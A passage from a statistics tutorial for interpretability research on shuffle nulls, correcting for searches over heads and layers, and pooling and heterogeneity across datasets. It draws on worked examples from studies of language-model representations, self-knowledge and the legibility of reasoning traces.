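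In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted model explained about 95 per cent of the variance in how activations differed between cues on held-out questions. Erasing the fitted direction moved the prediction by 0.28 per cent of the distance that changing the cue would have moved it. This effect was tiny, but its confidence interval excluded zero, and it was larger than that of covariance-matched random directions in all three runs. However, directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The result therefore missed the criterion set in advance, which required the upper confidence limit for this share to be below 50 per cent.

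The scrambled directions probably did so well because they were still fitted to measured differences between activations under two cues. Scrambling only assigns those differences to the wrong options, so the resulting direction still points to where activations change when the cue changes, but it has lost the information about which option the cue named. Random directions aren't fitted to these differences, so beating them was not evidence that the specific cue mattered. The scrambled null isn't perfectly matched either, since relabelling each question separately also changes which options the data compare with each other.

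Differences in scale don't affect Pearson's r, but they can affect the comparison between a real intervention and its null. Erasing a direction removes however much of the activation lies along it, so two directions of equal length can produce edits of different sizes. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real ones, so the comparison is fair. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test on a related intervention that replaced the component along the direction instead of erasing it. In that test, the real edits were roughly three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the random ones, so their size alone might explain the pass.

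### When the verdict depends on what the shuffle keeps

A shuffle can also keep some relationships in the data and destroy others. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, used two such shuffles to study whether language models know their own particular strengths. They asked 20 models whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks, and then had the models try. For each pair of models, they tested whether the more confident model on a question was also the more successful one. They measured this with Kendall's τ-b, a rank correlation based on how often two lists put a pair of items in the same order, with a correction for ties.

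The logic is easier to see with covariances, the unscaled form of Pearson's r. If p stands for performance and c for confidence, then

cov(pA − pB, cA − cB) = cov(pA, cA) + cov(pB, cB) − cov(pA, cB) − cov(pB, cA).

The first two terms measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the last two measure how well it predicts the other model's results.

One null shuffles all four lists separately, which makes every term zero on average. The observed values were slightly above this null, with a mean τ-b of 0.037 on SQuAD, a set of factual questions, and 0.025 on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. The other null gives each model its own random order of questions but keeps that model's confidence paired with its own results. This preserves the first two terms and makes the last two zero on average. The observed values were significantly below this null on every benchmark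 except MathBench, the paper's name for a set of competition mathematics problems.

The same data therefore show more agreement than chance by one standard and less than expected by the other. Moran and Whiting conclude that almost all of the models' self-knowledge is shared. A model's confidence reflects how hard a question is for language models in general, and it describes other models' results about as well as the model's own.

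The second null can't establish this alone, because it also removes the difficulty that models share on each question. Suppose performance is the sum of a shared difficulty with variance 3 and individual strengths with variance 1, and each model reports its own performance plus random noise with variance 4. Although these models have real knowledge of their individual strengths, the Pearson correlation between the differences would be √(1/5) = 0.45, while the second null would give √(4/8) = 0.71. When difficulty is shared, we should expect any noisy self-assessment to fall below the second null.

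Two other results support this case more strongly. First, the observed values barely exceed the first null, whereas the invented models would exceed it easily. Second, outside MathBench, the small excess disappears among pairs of models with similar accuracy, so it seems to come from pairs in which one model is both better overall and more confident. On MathBench the excess remains among pairs with similar accuracy, but it is concentrated in pairs of one model trained for reasoning and one that was not (median τ-b 0.129). The reasoning models often worked through the problem when asked whether they could solve it, so their confidence reflected an attempt.

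### Using a different trait as the baseline

A mechanism score for a trait such as agreeableness might instead track something more general, like how emotional a reply is or how much the rater likes it. To check, the researcher can correlate the score with ratings of other traits, collected in the same way. The idea comes from a 1959 framework by the psychologists Campbell and Fiske, which *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts to 56 AI benchmarks. Measures of the same concept should correlate more strongly than measures of different concepts. If measures of different concepts correlate strongly whenever they share a method, the method is producing some of the correlation.

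*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared directions for the same trait with directions for different traits, using 388 personality traits. For each trait, the researchers had a language model respond as a character high in the trait and as one low in it, and took the difference in activations as the trait's direction. They repeated this with up to five pairs of characters. Directions for the same trait from different pairs had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for randomly chosen directions of different traits. When they shuffled the trait labels 10,000 times, p was below 0.0001. Because the correlation between different traits was near zero, using the same method to build every direction contributes very little to the same-trait correlation on average.

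Randomly chosen traits are mostly unrelated, though, so this baseline is easy to beat. Related traits are harder to tell apart. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), which uses such directions to change a model's personality, reports noticeable overlap between some of them, such as those for agreeableness and openness.

When two traits are related, a correct mechanism for one should correlate with both. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) gives the expected size of the second correlation for networks that analyse images of tissue. In these networks, a group of features that detects one type of cell will also correlate with other types that occur nearby. If the features measure only the first type plus independent noise, their correlation with a second type equals their correlation with the first multiplied by the correlation between the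 two types. Their partial correlation with the second type, controlling for the first, is then zero.

For example, suppose a score correlates at 0.6 with ratings of agreeableness, and those ratings correlate at 0.7 with ratings of openness. The score should then correlate at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 with openness even if it measures only agreeableness. A value of 0.55 would suggest that it also tracks openness. A researcher who required a value near zero would wrongly reject a mechanism that tracks only agreeableness.

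### Nulls that are too strict

The structure that a null preserves may include part of the mechanism's real effect. In the earlier example of the neuron and word frequency, the neuron might really raise the logits of the common words that activate it. If frequency correlates at 0.9 with the neuron's activation, the activation correlates at 0.8 with the logit, and frequency acts only through the neuron, then frequency correlates at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 with the logit. Controlling for frequency would reduce the correlation between neuron and logit from 0.8 to 0.50, even though the whole 0.8 is causal. If frequency correlated at 0.99 with the activation, only 0.18 would remain.

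In this version, frequency is the input to the mechanism rather than a confound, so controlling for it discards most of the variation that the mechanism uses. The direct way to distinguish the two cases is to alter the neuron's activation while leaving the text unchanged, and check whether the logit changes (see "From correlation to cause: testing predicted effects of interventions").

Controls that nearly duplicate the mechanism score cause a similar loss. *Cell-Type-Specific Expression Is Hard to Predict from Bulk* (2026) tested a score meant to predict how accurately a model can recover one cell type's gene activity from a mixed tissue sample. The score had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with accuracy. Controlling for three simple quantities cut this to 0.15, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.24. But one of the three was the cell type's share of average gene activity, a simplified relative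 of the score that alone correlated at 0.60 with accuracy. The partial correlation shows whether the elaborate score is worth computing when the simple quantities are available. It is a poor guide to whether the idea behind the score is right, because the control contains much of the same idea.

The two measures of difference between models in the study by Tieman and Markou also overlap. Their rank correlation is 0.79, so holding the compression measure fixed leaves only about 38 per cent of the variance in the ranked differences in meaning. With capability controlled, difference in meaning had almost no association with shared mistakes (−0.019). Controlling for the compression measure as well made the association positive (+0.160). This positive association describes only the part of the difference in meaning that the compression measure does not capture, so it does not show that models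 whose answers differ more in meaning share more mistakes.

In *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, making the trait directions orthogonal removed most of their overlap but also made steering substantially less effective. This is experimental evidence that structure shared between traits can contribute to a mechanism's effect. A null that tested only the part of the mechanism unique to one trait would have missed this contribution.

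An untrained network can also be too strict a null. A trained model may depend on information that a random network would also carry forward, such as which words are in the review. If a probe does no better on the trained model than on the untrained one, its accuracy is not evidence that the model learned anything, but the model may still use the information.

For these reasons, *What Would Falsify It?* treats a failed control as only "not established". It also fixed its nulls and thresholds before looking at the test data, because anyone who chooses a null afterwards can nearly always find one weak enough to beat or strict enough to fail. When it is unclear whether a variable is a confound or part of the mechanism, the researcher can report the correlation both with and without the control. In the example of the working neuron, those figures would be 0.80 and 0.50.

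## Correcting for a search over layers, heads and features

So far, the mechanism score has come from one component that the researcher chose in advance. Many studies instead score every attention head, layer or feature in a model and report the one with the highest correlation.

Suppose a researcher correlates the scores of 1,024 attention heads with a model's output on 100 prompts, and none of the heads is related to the output. Each head's correlation varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√99, or about 0.10. About 51 of the heads would pass a test at the 5 per cent level by chance. If the heads are independent and their correlations are roughly normal, the best head's correlation is on average 3.25 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.33. Shuffling the outputs against that head's scores alone gives a p-value of about 0.0004. This would be correct if the researcher had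 picked the head before seeing the data, but it is too small for a head picked because its correlation was the highest.

The same effect explains the small p-values that Méloux and colleagues found in their random BERT network. They deliberately did not correct for the number of layers and components they searched, and they don't expect the correlations to remain significant after such a correction.

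### Repeating the whole search in every shuffle

The remedy is to treat the search as part of the statistic:

1. Compute the correlation for every head and note the highest.
2. Put the outputs in a random order, using the same order for all heads.
3. Recompute the correlation for every head and record only the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K recorded maxima.
5. Count how many of them are at least as high as the observed maximum, and calculate the permutation p-value as usual.

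The recorded maxima form the maximum-statistic null. A search produces at least one false positive exactly when the highest unrelated head exceeds the threshold. A threshold that the maximum exceeds in only 5 per cent of shuffles therefore limits the chance of any false positive to 5 per cent. For the 1,024 heads, that threshold is about 0.38, and the best head's correlation of 0.33 has a p-value of about 0.34. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* explains, for brain scans, that the same threshold applies to every location tested. Several heads can therefore pass at once.

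The correction depends on how many different rankings the searched heads produce. Four prompts have 24 possible orderings, so a single head that ranks them all correctly has p = 1/24. If the researcher chose it from two heads that rank the prompts differently, two of the 24 orderings would give one of the heads a perfect score, so p = 2/24. With 24 heads that each rank the prompts differently, one head always gets a perfect score, so p = 1. If two heads rank the prompts identically, p stays at 1/24 because the same ordering gives both a perfect score.

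This works only if all heads share the same shuffle. Separate shuffles would make duplicate heads look independent and set the threshold too high. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a method for analysing brain scans, shuffles complete images for the same reason.

If a strong negative correlation would also count as a finding, the researcher should record the largest absolute correlation in each shuffle. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging* warns against overlooking this step. For the 1,024 heads, using absolute values raises the average maximum across shuffles from 0.33 to about 0.35.

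Using the largest correlation in each shuffle to set the threshold is a problem when some components have longer-tailed nulls than others. Features that rarely fire can produce very high correlations by luck when the output also has a few extreme values, and these flukes then set the threshold for all the other features. Recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead puts the features on a common scale, but permutation p-values come in discrete steps, which can considerably reduce statistical power.

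Some searches that involve fitting can be repeated without a new fit for each shuffle. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for signs that a model was trained on benchmark questions, fits its probes by ridge regression, so the predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. Each shuffle then needs only one multiplication, and a thousand shuffles over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

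### Bonferroni correction and fresh data

Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/1,024 = 0.000049 for each of the 1,024 heads, with no need to record the maxima. For independent heads, this gives almost the same threshold as the maximum-statistic null, a correlation of about 0.38. *Large-scale directed network inference with multivariate transfer entropy and hierarchical statistical testing* (2019) derives the small difference. With independent tests, the maximum-statistic null is equivalent to the Dunn–Šidák correction, which here would require a p-value below 1 − 0.95^(1/1,024) = 0.000050.

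The two methods differ more when heads resemble one another. If the 1,024 heads were 64 groups of 16 identical heads, the maximum-statistic threshold would fall to about 0.31, while Bonferroni's would stay at 0.38. Bonferroni also needs at least 20,479 shuffles before any head's permutation p-value can be small enough to count as significant.

Bonferroni-type corrections are convenient when there are only a few tests. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran eight main tests of whether deleting particular directions from a model's activations harmed its performance more than deleting random ones. It used Holm's version, which multiplies the smallest p-value by eight, the next by seven, and so on. With 500 random baselines per test, the smallest possible p-value was 0.002, or 0.016 when multiplied by eight. All the corrected p-values were 0.02 or lower.

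Another approach is to test the chosen head on prompts that weren't used to choose it. This is a single test, so with 100 fresh prompts a correlation of 0.17 is enough for p < 0.05. Fresh prompts also give a fair estimate of the correlation's size. On the prompts used for the search, the chosen head's correlation is usually too high, even when its mechanism is real, because the search tends to select heads whose correlations were raised by noise. The maximum-statistic null corrects the p-value but not the inflated correlation.

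Splitting an existing dataset, however, leaves fewer prompts for the search, so a real effect is easier to miss. On 50 prompts, the strongest correlation among 1,024 unrelated heads averages about 0.45. A head with a true correlation of 0.4 would often rank below an unrelated head and not be tested on the second half of the data.

The test data must also be kept out of every selection step. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) used a classifier to tell which of two tasks people were doing from their brain scans. They selected promising locations in the brain using all the data before dividing it into training and test sets. The classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected locations without the test data, accuracy fell to chance for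 both the random numbers and the real scans. The same correction reduced the accuracy of a classifier for the kind of object people were looking at from above 90 per cent to about 75 per cent, which was still significant. They also found that 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 had at least one analysis that reused its selection data in this way.

### Do more capable networks become more alike?

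A search over layers also affects the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the models' capability. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of this rise comes from the models' size.

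The comparison uses two main kinds of score. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) builds a table for each network of how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, centres the two tables, and takes their cosine similarity. Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) finds the k inputs closest to each input in each network, and reports the share of these neighbours that the networks have in common.

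CKA rises with a layer's width d, the number of activations in it, when the number of inputs n is limited. In a wide layer of random activations, different inputs have little similarity to each other, but each input is identical to itself. The two networks' similarity tables then consist mostly of a large diagonal, so they match even if the networks are unrelated. For random activations, the chance level is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when d equals n and 0.89 when d is eight times n. The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01.

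Depth also inflates the reported similarity, because Huh and colleagues took the highest value over all pairs of layers. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the pairs were independent, the expected maximum would rise from about 3.1 to 3.5 standard deviations above the chance level. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble one another, but deeper models also tend to be wider.

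Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a maximum-statistic null. They shuffle the inputs of one model, apply that shuffle to all its layers, recompute the similarity of every pair of layers and record the highest. With 200 shuffles plus the observed value, they have 201 maxima, and the 191st smallest is the threshold τ for a 5 per cent level. The calibrated score is

(observed maximum − τ) / (1 − τ),

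or zero if the observed maximum is below τ. An observed maximum of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a perfect similarity of 1 stays at 1. In simulations of unrelated networks with 2 to 128 layers, the raw maximum rose with depth and the calibrated one stayed flat. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the inflation.

They then repeated the original comparison on 1,024 pairs of images and captions, with 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each measure, they correlated the language models' capability ranking with the similarity scores:

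| Similarity measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, linear | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a curved (RBF) similarity function | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA (leaves out the diagonal) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (rotates one network's activations onto the other's) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

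After calibration, all 204 pairs of models were still more alike than chance on both CKA and mKNN, most of them at the smallest p-value that 500 shuffles allow. But the trend in the global measures, which compare distances across the whole dataset, weakened. A version of CKA that responds only to exact distances between close neighbours did not exceed chance for most pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They found the same contrast when comparing video models with language models, though the mKNN trend appeared only with the larger video models.

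The paper describes the global trend as largely gone, yet linear CKA still has a correlation of 0.45 with capability. The 204 pairs contain only 12 language models, so they provide much less independent evidence about capability than 204 independent pairs would.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) objects that calibrating a maximum can remove a trend. The pair of layers with the highest chance similarity tends to set the threshold, even if the real similarity peaks at a different pair. Suppose the observed maximum rises from 0.40 in a small model to 0.50 in a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40. The calibrated score then falls from 0.25 to 0.17, even though the real similarity at the best-matching layers may have increased.

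They tested this in four families of language models and measured each trend as the Spearman correlation between model size and similarity. Calibrating the maximum changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, from 0.89 to −0.02 in BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so no trend in either family could be significant.

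Unbiased CKA has a chance level of zero in every layer, so by this argument calibration should hardly affect its trend. Calibration changed the trend by 0.06 or less in Shi and colleagues' data, but in the table above it removes the trend. One possible reason is that Gröger and colleagues pooled models from different families, while Shi and colleagues measured trends within each family. The growing agreement about neighbours looks well supported, but it is still unclear whether networks also converge in their global geometry.

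### Giving the null as many candidates as the search

A maximum is comparable only with other maxima over the same number of candidates. A small pilot experiment from 2026, which tried to read facts out of the small language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, shows what can go wrong. To find a person's native language, the researchers applied a rule learned from known examples to the model's activations for the person's name, then chose the language whose activations were closest to the result. They accepted an answer only if a database supported it through independent chains of other facts. All 55 native-language answers they accepted were correct.

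They then tried guessing "French" for everyone. This guess passed the same test 63 times, with a precision of 88.9 per cent, so much of the apparent success came from how common the answer was. A smaller effect remained after they excluded common answers and searched 62,000 subjects across several kinds of fact. In that search, 696 answers passed, compared with 32 when they used the wrong subject's activations. They could check 107 of a sample of 400 against outside sources, and 90.7 per cent of those 107 were right.

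In the same project, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features, and 41 of them seemed to identify a category, such as humans, with at least 90 per cent precision on held-out data. But 23 random directions passed the same test. In a stricter version, each feature had to beat the best of 24,576 random directions, and none did. The 41 features were therefore not good evidence that the autoencoder had learned categories. The failure doesn't show that it had learned none, because the stricter test also changed how the researchers measured a match, and each feature had only about eight usable activations.

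The other result came from searching about 396,000 neuron directions for ones that promote particular programming idioms. The researchers compared the best neuron for each idiom with 500 random directions and found a convincing match for all 13 idioms. This comparison was unfair because the best of 396,000 draws from a normal distribution averages about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 500 averages about 3.0. When they searched as many random directions as neurons, the best neurons did 0.7 to 1.8 times as well as the best random directions.

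### Searches that nobody wrote down

A researcher who tests only one head may still have searched over ways to analyse it. Three similarity measures, four sets of prompts, five layers and two rules for excluding outliers give 120 possible analyses. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 per cent level would be 99.8 per cent. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be far above 5 per cent.

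Small choices in an analysis can reverse its result. When Shi and colleagues prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, they found that CKA in the middle layer rose with model size in the BLOOMZ family, with a trend of 0.70. Under a different standard normalisation, the trend was −1.00. Exclusion rules can also change a result, and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* counts removing outliers as circular analysis if the researcher chooses the criterion after seeing the data and it affects the result.

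If the researcher can list the alternatives, the shuffle can include them. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) does this for attention heads in Gemma 4 31B, Google's language model. Four heads that mattered when the researchers switched them off all ranked in the top 38 of 192 heads on a score for copying text. Shuffling the scores gave p = 0.0013. Allowing the best of three cut-offs (30, 38 or 50 heads) raised this to 0.0037, and also allowing a choice of three scores raised it to 0.0133, which is ten times the original value but still below 0.05. Allowing three cut-offs raised the p-value less than three separate tests would have, because any four heads in the top 30 are also in the top 38 and the top 50. *Mega‐analysis methods in ENIGMA* gives similar advice for brain imaging, where corrections often cover the locations in a scan but leave out the different measurements and hypotheses that researchers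 tried.

Researchers often can't reconstruct the list of analyses they tried. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who switch between plotting and testing their data for months, until they no longer know which came first. One way to avoid this is to commit to a single analysis beforehand. *Excess Separability* names one statistic in advance and so needs no correction across layers. If the exploration has already happened, the researcher can write down the chosen head, metric, prompt type and exclusion rule, then collect new prompts and run that one analysis. The p-value on the new prompts is valid however many alternatives the researcher tried earlier.

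## How averages over datasets hide differences between tasks

A researcher who tests one mechanism on several datasets can pool all the data points and report a single correlation, or report a separate correlation for each dataset or task. Many papers instead report the average of the separate correlations. Unlike the pooled correlation, this average can't have the opposite sign to every separate correlation, but it may not be close to any of them.

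### How pooling can reverse a correlation

Suppose a mechanism predicts the order of the outputs perfectly on two tasks. Three arithmetic prompts have scores of 1, 2 and 3 and outputs of 7, 8 and 9. Three translation prompts have scores of 4, 5 and 6, and their outputs also rise by 1 from each prompt to the next. The pooled correlation depends on the level of the translation outputs:

| Translation outputs | r within each task | Pooled r |
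|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | −0.72 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 13, 14, 15 | 1 | 0.97 |

The numerator of the pooled r is the sum of two parts:

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = ΣSₖ + Σnₖ(x̄ₖ − x̄)(ȳₖ − ȳ).

Sₖ is the numerator of r within dataset k, which has nₖ points and means x̄ₖ and ȳₖ. The first part is 2 + 2 = 4 in every row of the table. The second part depends only on the tasks' averages and is −27, 0 and 27 across the rows. Tasks can differ in their average outputs for reasons unrelated to the mechanism, such as difficulty or answer length.

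A reversal like the one in the first row is called Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with a simplified version of graduate admissions at Berkeley. Overall, 84 per cent of men and 78 per cent of women get in. But women do better in both faculties. One admits 97 per cent of women and 91 per cent of men, and the other admits 33 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. Men have the higher overall rate because women are more likely than men to apply to the faculty that rejects most applicants.

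*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) reports a correlation that changed sign when data from three language models were pooled. Each data point was a pair of languages in one model. The score measured how similarly the model represents the two languages, and the output was how well its ability to recognise names transferred between them. The Spearman correlation was 0.60, 0.37 and 0.51 within the three models, but −0.18 over all 396 points. AfriBERTa had the highest similarity scores but the worst average performance, and this difference between models outweighed the positive relation within each.

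Pooling can also lead a researcher to choose the wrong statistic. *Structure, Association, and Decision Value* (2026) tested ways to estimate a question's difficulty from a model's activations. One statistic had a pooled correlation of 0.296 with the outcome, which fell to 0.061 after controlling for language. Another went from −0.009 to −0.127 under the same control. A researcher choosing by pooled correlation would have kept the first and discarded the second, even though the second had the stronger correlation after the control. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin, 2021) describes a similar problem with measures that predict a network's accuracy on new data from its weights. Measures of the weights' scale did well across all networks but could do poorly among networks of the same depth, while measures of the shape of the weights' distribution did the opposite.

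A correlation across group averages can differ from the correlation within groups without either being wrong. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) examined how a model's confidence relates to its faithfulness, meaning how far its answer depends on its written reasoning. The correlation was −0.97 across language averages and −0.01 within languages. Over 216 variants of the analysis, the mean absolute correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them. We should expect this if a property of the whole language, such as how little the model knows in it, drives both confidence and faithfulness. The result supports a claim about languages, but it doesn't help predict which questions in a given language the model will answer faithfully. The −0.97 correlation is also strong partly because averaging removes most of the noise in single questions.

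Subtracting each dataset's own means from its scores and outputs before pooling removes the part of the numerator that comes from differences between dataset means. This prevents pooling from reversing a correlation that has the same sign in every dataset, but it still combines the datasets into a single coefficient.

### Two sets of results with the same average

Suppose a researcher tests a mechanism on four datasets of 100 independent points each, with two possible sets of results. In the mixed set, the mechanism works on two datasets and fails on the other two. In the uniform set, it works moderately well on all four. The intervals are 95 per cent Fisher intervals.

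| Dataset | Mixed set: r | Interval | Shuffle z | Uniform set: r | Interval | Shuffle z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 8.0 | 0.375 | 0.19 to 0.53 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.82 | 7.5 | 0.375 | 0.19 to 0.53 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.19 to 0.53 | 3.7 |
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.29 to 0.10 | −1.0 | 0.375 | 0.19 to 0.53 | 3.7 |
| Average r | 0.375 | | | 0.375 | | |

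If the scores and outputs have the same means and spreads in every dataset, the pooled correlation is also 0.375 in both sets.

A combined z-score doesn't distinguish the two sets either. The usual method adds the four z-scores and divides by √4, which is the standard deviation of the sum when the z-scores are independent and there is no association. The sum is 14.9 in both sets, so the combined z is 7.5 in both. For k datasets of equal size n, z = r√(n − 1), so the combined z is the average r multiplied by √(k(n − 1)), and sets with the same average r always get the same combined z.

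The combined z tests the hypothesis that no dataset has an association, so a high value is evidence for an association in at least one. One dataset with r = 0.80 and three with r = 0 would give a combined z of 4.0. A claim that the mechanism works on all four datasets requires each one to pass, so it depends on the lowest z, which is 3.7 in the uniform set and −1.0 in the mixed set.

Many researchers average Fisher's transformed values f, the same values used for confidence intervals, because the sampling error of f is nearly the same for strong and weak correlations. In the mixed set, the four values of f are 1.099, 0.973, 0.050 and −0.100. Their mean is 0.505, which converts back to a correlation of 0.47. The uniform set stays at 0.375. The transform stretches distances near 1, so the two strong correlations pull the average upwards. Fisher averaging is a good way to estimate a single correlation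 shared by all the datasets, but when they don't share one, 0.47 describes the mixed set no better than 0.375 does.

### Measuring heterogeneity

Even if a mechanism works equally well everywhere, its correlations will differ a little between datasets because each is a finite sample. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond that. Cochran's Q compares the observed variation with what sampling error would produce:

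Q = Σwₖ(fₖ − f̄)², with wₖ = nₖ − 3,

where f̄ is the average of the fₖ, weighted by wₖ. If the true correlations are all equal, Q follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose mean is k − 1.

In the mixed set, the squared distances from 0.505 sum to 1.145, so Q = 97 × 1.145 = 111. With 3 degrees of freedom, Q would exceed 7.8 by chance only 5 per cent of the time, and the p-value for 111 is below 10⁻²⁰. In the uniform set, Q = 0, which is lower than real data would normally give.

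I² expresses the excess as a share of Q:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q,

or zero if this is negative. For the mixed set it is 108/111, or 97 per cent. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* explains that I² is the proportion of the observed variance that reflects real differences, and that it contains no information about how large those differences are. Four datasets of 10,000 points with correlations of 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36 have an I² of 88 per cent, although the mechanism works about equally well on all of them. For this reason *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* advises against calling an I² low, medium or high.

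The between-dataset variance, τ², does measure the size of the differences. With datasets of equal size, it is the sample variance of the f values minus the part due to sampling error:

τ² = 1.145/3 − 1/97 = 0.371.

Its square root, τ, is 0.61. One standard deviation either side of the average on Fisher's scale corresponds to correlations from −0.10 to 0.81.

These formulas assume that the points within a dataset are independent. If the 100 points were tokens worth only 25 independent points, Q would be about 25 instead of 111. A researcher who counts every token as an independent point will therefore find heterogeneity too easily. When the Fisher approximation is doubtful, a shuffle can supply the null distribution for Q. The researcher standardises the scores and outputs within each dataset, randomly reassigns the score-output pairs across datasets, and recomputes Q after each shuffle.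 This removes the differences between datasets but preserves the overall association, because each score stays with its output. The method assumes that the standardised pairs would have the same distribution in every dataset if the correlations were equal.

### Differences that do not come from the mechanism

Two datasets can have very different correlations even though the network uses the same mechanism on both. One common reason is that the scores vary less in one of them. If a dataset contains only a narrow range of scores, the noise in the outputs makes up more of their variation. Let u be the standard deviation of the scores in the narrow dataset divided by that in the wide one. If the slope and the noise are the same in both, then

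r(narrow) = u × r / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

For r = 0.7 and u = 0.5, this gives 0.35/√0.6325 = 0.44. The slope of the regression line doesn't shrink in this way, so comparing slopes is a useful check when scores and outputs have the same units in every dataset.

Noisy measurement also lowers correlations. The reliability of a list is the share of its variance that is not measurement noise, and

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of scores × reliability of outputs).

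Suppose the output is how often a model refuses a prompt, estimated from 20 answers per prompt. The true rates average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts, so their variance is 0.010. Sampling noise adds about 0.012, which gives a reliability of 0.45. A true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.47, and even a perfect predictor would reach only √0.45 = 0.67. With 200 answers per prompt, the true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.66.

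Noise shared by two measurements can raise the correlation between them. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) added meaningless text before 1,690 questions and tested whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicted how much its accuracy changed. The raw Spearman correlation was 0.66, but both quantities were calculated from the same answers to the original questions, so random errors in those answers affected both. Using separate answers for each quantity reduced the correlation to 0.21.

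A third artefact appears when a task is so easy or so hard that the outputs barely vary. Zhang and colleagues found that the meaningless text hardly changed GPT-4.1's results on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. But the model got only 3.8 per cent of the questions right to begin with, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

These formulas also show when an artefact is too small to explain a difference. A narrow range could reduce the mixed set's correlation from 0.80 to 0.05 only if the spread of scores in dataset 3 were less than 4 per cent of that in dataset 1. Noise could do so only if it made up more than 99 per cent of the variance in the outputs. Neither a narrow range nor noise can turn a positive correlation into a negative one.

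Sampling error can produce differences like these between datasets. With ten points per dataset and a true correlation of 0.375 everywhere, 95 per cent of observed correlations would fall between about −0.33 and 0.81, a range that includes all four values in the mixed set. The choice of texts can add further variation. When van der Ben and colleagues scored descriptions of features in Pythia-160M on four random draws of texts, the average simulation scores were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52 and 0.08. A difference of that size between two datasets would mean little unless it appeared again with a new draw from each.

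Confounds can also differ between datasets. On each of six image datasets, *Geometric Stability* (2026) correlated a measure of the stability of a network's representations with how much probe accuracy varied. Dividing this variability by the probes' average accuracy gave a positive correlation for Flowers-102 (0.384) and negative correlations for the other five. Partial correlations controlling for average accuracy were negative for all six, though not significant for Flowers-102 (−0.073) and one other. The positive correlation for Flowers-102 may therefore have come from dividing by average accuracy.

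Controlling for a confound can also reveal a difference. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studied about a dozen models that write out their reasoning. The score was how often a weaker model reached the right answer when it continued a model's partial reasoning. The output was a weak monitor's precision, the share of the traces it flagged that contained an error.

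| Dataset | Spearman correlation | After controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.77 | −0.09 |

Reasoning length could account for all of the raw correlation on GPQA, even though the raw correlations look consistent across datasets. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that checking science answers requires factual knowledge that the weak monitor lacks. With so few models, the last correlation has an interval of roughly −0.65 to 0.55, so there could still be a moderate relation on GPQA.

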